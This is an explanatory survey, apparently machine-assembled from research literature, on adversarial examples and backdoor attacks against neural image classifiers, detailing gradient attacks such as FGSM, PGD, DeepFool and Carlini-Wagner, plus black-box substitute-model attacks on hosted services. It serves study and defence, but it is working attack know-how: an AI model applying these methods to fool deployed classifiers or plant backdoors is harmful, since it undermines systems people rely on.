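# Adversarial examples and backdoor attacks on neural classifiers: how they work and how well defences hold up

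## What are adversarial examples and backdoors?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it as before. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that makes it give the output an attacker wants whenever an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. On other inputs, the model behaves normally. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A typical adversarial example is a photograph of a cat with faint noise added, which the classifier labels "truck". A typical backdoored model classifies road signs correctly, except that it labels any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign.

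### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three (for red, green and blue), each normally a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A neural classifier takes this list, $x$, and passes it through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. The adjustable numbers in those layers are the weights, $w$. The last layer produces the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one raw score for each of the $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

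$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, logits of 5, 2 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "truck" become probabilities of about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The classifier's answer, $f_w(x)$, is the class with the highest probability.

The loss measures how wrong the output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true label. For the image in the example, the loss is about 0.05 if the true label is cat and about 3.1 if it is dog.

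The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, so it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights. It computes the loss on a small batch of labelled images, moves the weights a small step against the gradient ($w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size), and repeats both steps many thousands of times. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, to find which small changes to the image would raise the loss fastest. Most attacks with access to the weights start from this gradient.

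Three public image collections appear often in this research. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 values), in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values), also in ten classes, such as "airplane", "cat" and "truck". ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly crop these to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 values per image.

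### How large a change may be

An attacker who may change an image without limit can simply replace the cat with a truck, and then the classifier makes no mistake. Researchers therefore cap the size of the perturbation $\delta$ with a norm. Three are standard:

- The L0 norm counts the values that change at all. It suits attacks that alter a few pixels, however strongly.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
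- The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

The budget ε is the largest norm the perturbation may have. On CIFAR-10 the most common choice is an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, about 3% of the range. If every value moves by the full 8 levels, the L2 norm of the perturbation is about 1.74. A common L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 levels to every value or 127 levels to a single one.

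Changing each value by up to eight levels rarely gives a person trouble with the picture, but it allows too many images to check one by one. Each value can take up to 17 settings (from 8 levels down to 8 levels up), so there are as many as $17^{3072}$ permitted images around a single photograph, or roughly 1 followed by 3,780 zeros.

A norm is only a proxy for the real requirement that the true label stay the same. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance, although hardly anyone would notice the change. Researchers still use norms because they are exact and easy to compute with.

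### The two attacks defined

Take a classifier $f_w$ and an image $x$ that it correctly assigns to class $y$. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ for which

$$f_w(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $p$ specifies the norm, $d$ is the number of values in the image, and the last condition keeps every value in the valid range. This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $t$ in advance and needs $f_w(x+\delta) = t$.

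A backdoor attack produces a model with different weights, $w'$, along with a trigger. Write $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger inserted, for instance with a small white square in one corner. For most images $x$, the attacker wants

$$f_{w'}(x) = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{w'}(T(x)) = t.$$

The first condition hides the attack, because an owner who tests the model on ordinary images finds normal accuracy. The second condition is what the attacker gains from the attack.

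Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, express both attacks in one formula, with a term for each of three requirements: the change should be hard to notice, the model's predictions should still match people's on unaltered inputs, and they should differ from people's on the attacker's inputs. The formula uses only the honestly trained model's weights for adversarial examples and only the corrupted model's weights for backdoors.

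| | Adversarial example | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | At test time | Before the model goes into use, and again at test time |
| What the attacker alters | The input; the weights stay as they are | The weights (directly, or through the training data or code), and later the input |
| What the attacker needs at test time | A perturbation, usually computed afresh for each input | The ability to put the trigger into the input |
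| How researchers measure success | Robust accuracy under a stated budget, compared with clean accuracy | Attack success rate, together with clean accuracy |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of such attacks. It describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. That is true of backdoors planted through poisoned data, but the taxonomy also lists control of the source code as a way to plant one. The distinction in the table's third row is also less clear-cut, because the taxonomy describes universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most images. An attacker can reuse such a pattern much like a trigger, although the weakness it exploits arose from ordinary training and nobody planted it.

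Triggers need not be small in any norm, either. Vassilev and colleagues cite sunglasses and earrings that served as triggers against face recognition, which are easy to see but don't look suspicious.

### What the attacker knows

A result about an attack or a defence means little without a threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights and any defence. Researchers assume this even though it is often unrealistic, because they want to know the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that perturbations computed on it also work on the real one. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know the network's architecture but not its weights.

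The term "black-box" can exaggerate the attacker's ignorance. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, points out that an attacker always knows what task the classifier performs, and so roughly what data it learned from. With images, the attacker also knows that the inputs are pixels.

The word "targeted" is also ambiguous. In older security work it meant an attack on particular inputs or users, whatever the resulting error, so Biggio and Roli prefer to call the two kinds of adversarial example "error-specific" and "error-generic" instead of "targeted" and "untargeted". The term "targeted poisoning" still has the older sense. In the NIST taxonomy, it means tampering with training data to change the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, without using a trigger.

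### How to score an attack or a defence

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier labels 9,400 of the 10,000 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. An attack with a budget of 8/255 finds perturbations that make the classifier mislabel 4,400 of those images, which leaves 5,000 correct and a robust accuracy of 50%. If a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer on 3,000 of the correctly labelled images, the certified accuracy is 30%.

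The accuracy against a perfect attacker lies between the last two figures. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and robust accuracy is an upper bound because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. Robust accuracy therefore depends as much on the attack as on the classifier. Figures at one budget can also mislead. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget, because the classifier with the better clean accuracy may lose it faster as the budget grows.

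For backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, excluding inputs that already belong to that class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its 10 classes, so the rate is measured on the 9,000 images outside the target class. If the trigger sends 8,910 of them to the target class, the rate is 99%. This rate should be reported with clean accuracy, because a model that labelled every image "truck" would have a 100% success rate for that target class, but its owner would easily notice that its clean accuracy was only 10%.

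### From spam filters to deep networks

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed how to get past spam filters that used linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word in a message. The spammer misspells words that count towards spam or adds words typical of honest mail, starting with those that have the largest weights, so that the message needs few changes and stays readable. Many researchers hoped nonlinear models would resist attacks better. As Biggio and Roli recount, Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past one nonlinear detector. They credited the nonlinearity, but they had in effect designed their attack for linear classifiers.

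Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017), attacked nonlinear classifiers. Their attack moves the input in small steps down the gradient of the classifier's "malicious" score and pulls it back to the edge whenever it strays beyond the allowed distance. They tested it on detectors that count keywords in PDF files. Removing keywords tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add them. With the detectors set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, adding 5 to 10 keywords got malicious files past a linear support vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) almost every time. The attacker could also plan the attack without the real detector, using a substitute trained on just 100 samples, with only slightly lower success rates.

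Neural networks at first looked much more robust in these tests. Their score was nearly flat away from the decision boundary, so the gradient was too small to guide the attack, which stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the input towards known harmless files, evasion became much more successful. A stalled attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. In the paper's small MNIST demonstration, a classifier mistakes a 3 for a 7 after the image is changed by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, or about 6 per pixel on average. Biggio and Roli later described this as an attack on nonlinear algorithms, but the classifier in that experiment was linear.

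Szegedy and colleagues independently found gradient-based attacks in the same year, while trying to understand what deep image networks had learned, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Backdoors in neural networks followed with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which showed that a malicious training provider could return a network containing one. Chen and colleagues published a related attack at about the same time.

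Many papers date the whole field to 2013 or 2014. Biggio and Roli dispute this, and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) call it a "widespread misconception" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work. Biggio has some stake in the matter, having published earlier attacks, but the spam papers confirm that the field is older. Vassilev and colleagues trace it back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. Tekeste and colleagues agree that the rest of computing took notice only around 2014.

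### How the surveys divide the field

The NIST taxonomy first separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones. It then sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unusable, make it give outputs that serve the attacker, or extract private information. Adversarial examples and backdoors fall under the second goal, which NIST calls an integrity violation. Tekeste and colleagues instead follow a model's life cycle, from data collection through training and evaluation to deployment, and connect the attacks at each stage to industrial standards and regulation.

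Wu and colleagues give the most detailed life-cycle ordering in a survey published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in May 2026. It has five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference (use on new inputs). Adversarial examples occur only at inference. An attacker inserts a backdoor at pre-training by poisoning the data, or during training if they control it, and a trigger activates the backdoor at inference. The ordering also includes a third family, weight attacks, in which the attacker changes the stored weights of an honestly trained model, either by editing them after training or by flipping bits in the memory of the device that runs it. The companion survey, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), arranges defences by the same life cycle. In the 2026 journal version, Wu, Zhu and colleagues argue that isolated defences cannot stop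 an attacker who combines several stages.

NIST has no separate category for weight attacks and classifies direct manipulation of a model's parameters as "model poisoning". This is partly a matter of convention, because editing stored weights can make a model respond to a trigger just as poisoned data can, and someone who receives only the finished model may be unable to tell which method the attacker used.

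## How is an adversarial perturbation computed?

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can set up the search for an adversarial example in two ways. One is to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_w(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The other is to fix a budget and look for the perturbation within it that does the most damage, as measured by the loss:

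$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares about 100 attack programs, calls these the minimum-norm and fixed-budget families. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, while a fixed-budget attack returns a success or a failure at one budget ε. Results from a minimum-norm attack also give the success rate at any ε, which is the share of images whose distance is at most ε. Rerunning a fixed-budget attack with smaller budgets until it fails estimates the minimum distance for an image.

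For a deep network, no formula solves either problem, so attackers search step by step using gradients. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that any distance such a search finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

### A case small enough to solve by hand

Linear classifiers do have exact solutions. Take one with three inputs, which computes the score

$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.6$$

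and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the score is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.15, so the answer is "cat".

Suppose the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.05. To lower the score as far as possible, they lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one, each by the full 0.05. The input becomes (0.45, 0.55, 0.45). The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.175, to −0.025, and the answer changes to "dog". Random noise of the same size would probably fail, because only one of the eight ways to move three inputs up or down by 0.05 lowers the score by more than 0.15, its starting value.

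The smallest perturbation that flips the answer depends on the norm:

| Norm | Smallest perturbation | Its size |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.043, +0.043, −0.043) | 0.15 / 3.5 = 0.043 |
| L2 | (−0.057, +0.029, −0.014) | 0.15 / 2.29 = 0.065 |
| L0 | (−0.075, 0, 0) | 1 value changed |

For L∞, the attacker finds the perturbation size by dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights, 3.5. For L2, they divide the score by the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{4 + 1 + 0.25} \approx 2.29$, and move each input in proportion to its weight. These sizes bring the score exactly to zero, so the perturbation must be very slightly larger to change the classification.

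### The first attack on deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the minimum-norm problem in its targeted form, with L2 distance. They wanted the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the network give a chosen label $l$. An optimiser cannot work with the condition "the label is $l$" directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. They replaced the condition with a loss that is low when the network favours $l$, and minimised

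$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^d$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the sum penalises distance. They minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses past gradients to estimate how the function curves and keeps every pixel within its valid range. A larger $c$ gives a smaller perturbation but may leave the label unchanged, so they repeated the minimisation while searching over $c$. They write that they looked for the minimum $c$, but since $c$ multiplies the distance here, the smallest perturbation should come from the largest value that still changes the label. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but for a neural network it is an approximation.

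"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, multiplying by 28 gives the L2 norm, so a distortion of 0.06 is an L2 norm of about 1.7. On a network with two hidden layers of 100 units (FC100-100-10), an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused only 5% errors on the same network. The attack also made AlexNet, a large ImageNet network, classify photographs of various things as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065, less than 2 of the 255 brightness levels.

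They then tested each MNIST model on the examples made for the others. The table gives the percentage of images that each model got wrong, rounded to whole numbers. Three of the models are linear and differ in λ, the strength of a penalty on large weights. AE400-10 is a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input.

| Examples made for | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | Linear, λ = 0.01 | Linear, λ = 1 | FC100-100-10 | FC200-200-10 | AE400-10 | Average distortion |
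|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 100 | 12 | 23 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 87 | 100 | 35 | 36 | 27 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 72 | 76 | 100 | 48 | 47 | 34 | 0.14 |
| FC100-100-10 | 29 | 14 | 21 | 100 | 7 | 2 | 0.058 |
| FC200-200-10 | 38 | 14 | 24 | 20 | 100 | 3 | 0.065 |
| AE400-10 | 23 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
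| Noise of 0.3 | 16 | 11 | 23 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Nothing (unaltered images) | 7 | 10 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The linear model with λ = 1 misclassifies 21.2% of unaltered images, so its 21.1% error on examples made for FC100-100-10 shows no transfer. The results for FC100-100-10 are clearer evidence of transfer, because it makes no mistakes on the unaltered images. It misclassifies 20.3% of the examples made for FC200-200-10 and 48.1% of those made for the λ = 1 model, though the latter have more than twice the distortion.

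Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network had an error rate of 5.9% on test images perturbed to fool the first, compared with 2.4% on images with noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. So the examples do not depend entirely on one training set, but at their original size they lost most of their effect on the other network.

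### One signed step

L-BFGS needs many gradients per image, and the search over $c$ multiplies the cost. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took up the fixed-budget problem and reduced the work to a single gradient. Write $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Close to $x$, the loss is roughly linear:

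$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker can only influence the sum. Under an L∞ budget, each $\delta_i$ may take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The best choice is therefore +ε wherever $g_i$ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes the same signed step as in the three-input example. The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. For a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the perturbation that raises the loss most when each input can change by at most ε. On one such model, trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, it raised the error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

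Deep networks did little better. With the same budget, FGSM made a maxout network (in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums) misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. At ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional maxout network misclassify 87.15% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 images.

An ε of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, which would be obvious in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defended using it for MNIST because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits easily. They also saw the success of such a crude method as support for their view that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

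### Many small steps

The linear approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore introduced the basic iterative method, which replaces the single step with many small ones and computes a new gradient before each. Each step changes every pixel value by one brightness level, then clips the image so that no value is more than ε from its original. For ε = 8 levels, the paper used 10 steps.

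They compared the two methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then fell almost no further until ε passed 32 levels. The iterative method did more damage at every budget below 48 levels, with finer perturbations. Because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, they also introduced a targeted version, which steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image.

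Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the iterative attack the form that became standard, projected gradient descent (PGD). (The attack climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its negative.) It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, $x^t$.
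3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. For L∞ this only means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In one formula, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

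An attacker can repeat the procedure from new random starts and keep any perturbation that works. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2 levels, with 20 steps in their hardest test. Biggio and colleagues had already used a similar loop in 2013.

A search of this kind can get stuck on a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at many separate points, about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does.

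"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that restarts and extra steps still made some difference against an MNIST network trained on PGD examples to make it robust. The network's accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts, so the stronger attack caused over 50% more errors.

A bigger difficulty is that a high loss does not guarantee a wrong label. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. If an attack pushes that probability down to 30% but spreads the other 70% over nine classes, the true class may still come first. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, describe an example from a ten-class model with a budget of 8/255. One perturbation of an image reached a loss of 1.196 but failed, because the true class had a probability of 30.3% and the runner-up 20.2%. Another perturbation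 of the same image reached a loss of 1.057 and succeeded, with 34.7% for the true class and 57.5% for another. On CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist PGD, they found that PGD failed on 1.5% to 3% of images despite reaching a higher loss than another attack that succeeded. So the conjecture about maxima may well be right about the loss but still overstate how reliably PGD finds errors.

### Stepping to the nearest boundary

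While FGSM and its successors worked within a budget, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, went back to the minimum-norm problem. They started from the exact solution for a linear classifier. With two classes and a score $s(x)$, the shortest L2 step to the boundary is

$$\delta = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

which for the three-input classifier gives the L2 row of the first table. DeepFool treats a network as if it were linear around the current point, takes this step, and starts again from where it lands. With several classes, each round has three parts:

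1. For every class $k$ other than the original one, $y$, compute the gap between the two logits, $|z_k - z_y|$, and the difference between their gradients, $v_k = \nabla z_k - \nabla z_y$.
2. Estimate the distance to each class's boundary as $|z_k - z_y| / \|v_k\|_2$, and pick the class with the smallest.
3. Move to that estimated boundary. If the label has not changed, begin another round.

The steps often end on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. For the L∞ version, they divide by the sum of absolute values instead of the length, as with the 3.5 in the example. The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

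DeepFool was much faster than L-BFGS and found perturbations at least as small. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average DeepFool perturbation had 2.3% of the L2 norm of the image and took 1.1 seconds to compute on a laptop. L-BFGS perturbations averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds, while FGSM perturbations averaged 12% and took 0.18 seconds. The comparison with FGSM is somewhat unfair because FGSM is designed for the L∞ norm and here used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) presents a family of successors that find smaller L2 perturbations with little computation.

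### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the formulation of Szegedy and colleagues and tested alternatives for each of its parts. They wanted an attack strong enough to break defensive distillation, a training method that had stopped the earlier ones. For L2, they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta)$$

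where $h$ is zero or less only if the network gives the target label $t$. The constant now multiplies the attack term, so a larger $c$ favours success over a small perturbation.

They compared seven candidates for $h$ and settled on one that uses the logits:

$$h(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are 5, 2 and 0 and the target is "dog", then $h = 3$, and the attack has to close that gap. With κ = 0, increasing the target's logit brings no further benefit once it equals the highest other logit. A larger κ makes the optimiser continue until the target's logit is higher by κ, which takes a larger perturbation but produces an example that fools other models more often.

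The choice of $h$ affected both the success rate and the size of the perturbation. On MNIST with random targets, the logit version and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, with average L2 distances of about 3.5 and 4.4 respectively. Three other candidates, all functions of the softmax probabilities, succeeded only 44% to 74% of the time, depending on how the attack kept pixels in range.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that the gradient of the cross-entropy version changes greatly between an image and its adversarial example. Along that path, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. They measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ for the cross-entropy version near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far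 too large near the boundary, where the distance term has almost no effect on the optimiser. With logits, one value of $c$ can work for the whole search.

The aim is to find the smallest $c$ that works for each image. In the MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with needlessly large perturbations. Carlini and Wagner use binary search, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success. In their evaluation, they ran 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of Adam (a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes).

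To keep pixels in range, the attack writes the perturbed image as $x + \delta = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(u) + 1)$ and optimises $u$ instead of $\delta$. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every value of $u$ gives a valid image and the optimiser needs no clipping. The attack then rounds each value to a whole brightness level. Rounding can undo such small perturbations, in which case a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again.

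Gradient descent works poorly with the L0 and L∞ norms, so each needs a workaround. For L0, the attack runs the L2 version, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, freezes it at its original value, and repeats until it can no longer find an adversarial example. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so the optimiser flips back and forth between two pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, and multiply τ by 0.9 each time all the changes are below it.

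When each image was given its easiest target, the new L2 attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, the averages were 0.32 and 0.91. The improvement under L∞ was smaller. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the new L∞ attack averaged 0.013 and the iterative sign method 0.014. For the easiest targets, the iterative method did better, averaging 0.0078 against 0.0092. The new L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

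### How the attacks compare now

Papers that introduce an attack tend to compare it with older ones under conditions that suit the new one. To try to remove this bias, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. They scored each implementation from 0 to 100 by how close it came, over the whole range of perturbation budgets, to the best result any attack had found for each image.

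For L∞ on CIFAR-10, two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored highest at about 97.5. The basic iterative method scored 94.6. The five worst attacks included FGSM (62.9), the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (62.5) and DeepFool (46.8). The Carlini-Wagner attack needs many rounds of optimisation, so its score under a cap on passes reflects how much computation it needs more than what it can find with unlimited time. Most of the leading attacks use only the gradient's direction, not its size, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size.

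An attack's score also depended on the code used to run it. Under the L1 norm (the sum of all absolute changes), APGD scored 90.9 in its original code but about 26 in a popular software library. By default, the library restarts the attack several times, which uses up its passes.

Some newer attacks combine features of the two families. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which *HO-FMN* (2024) describes and tunes, starts with no limit ε on the size of the perturbation. It takes gradient steps to look for an adversarial example within the current ε, and shrinks ε while the image is adversarial. This finds a minimum distance without a separate search over $c$. The attack scored 90.8 for L2 on CIFAR-10, close to the best score of 92.9.

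Liu and colleagues designed their attack, SDM, to address cases where the loss is high but the predicted label is still correct. SDM first lowers the probability of the true class, then lowers those of the other classes one after another so that the probability they lose goes to the strongest rival. They tested it with a budget of 8/255 on four CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, each trained by a different method to resist attacks. On average, SDM succeeded on 54.3% of test images, compared with 49.3% for PGD, 50.1% for APGD and 52.5% for a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with the same budget. The gap between PGD and SDM ranged from about 2 to about 6 percentage points depending on the training method, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the robustness of some of these defences more than others.

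## What if the attacker has less access to the model or the input?

The attacks in the last section follow the gradient, which an attacker can compute only with the model's weights. An attacker targeting a commercial service usually sees only its outputs, sometimes just a label. If the classifier gets its images from a camera, the attacker may also be unable to set pixel values directly. Attacks under these limits take more work or are less reliable, but researchers have found ways around each limit, at least under test conditions.

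### Attacking a substitute

Szegedy and colleagues had found that some examples made for one network also fool another. An attacker can exploit this by training a substitute for the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this without the target's training data, using only the labels it returned. Their attack has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as 100 handwritten digits.
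2. Ask the target for a label for each input, and train a substitute network on the results.
3. For each input, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the label the target gave. Move every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and add the new image to the set, which doubles its size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Run FGSM on the finished substitute.

In step 3, the attacker looks for inputs where the substitute's output changes quickly, because the target's labels for those inputs reveal the most about its decision boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute learned nothing useful.

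They tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers automatically on customers' data. They uploaded MNIST and got access to a model with 94.97% accuracy, but could not see its design or weights. They started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, to 6,400 inputs. The substitute trained on these inputs had only 67% accuracy on MNIST test images. Even so, MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made using the substitute with an ε of 0.3 (about 76 brightness levels). When they started with 150 MNIST test images instead, it misclassified 84.24%.

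Papernot and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that the substitute's architecture matters little. With an ε of 0.4, a substitute with the same architecture as the target reached 76% transfer, while eight other architectures ranged from 43% to 66%.

Because the set doubles each round, the number of queries grows quickly. Extending only a random sample of fixed size in the later rounds slows this growth. With this change, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed only 800 queries to make models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples, respectively (*Transferability in Machine Learning*). As with MetaMind, the researchers attacked models they had created on their own accounts, not someone else's product.

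### What makes examples transfer better

For photographs, an attacker can often use public ImageNet networks as substitutes instead of copying the target. However, a stronger attack on the substitute may transfer less well. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of attacks computed on one network, Inception-v3, and transferred to a related one, Inception-v4. FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 64.6% of images and Inception-v4 on 23.5%. The basic iterative method fooled Inception-v3 more often (99.9%) but Inception-v4 less often (14.8%). The paper compares this to overfitting in training, because many small steps exploit details of one network that others do not share.

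One remedy is momentum, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Instead of following the latest gradient, the attack follows a running sum of all the gradients so far:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, and μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the sum. Momentum steadies the direction of the steps and helps the attack escape poor local maxima.

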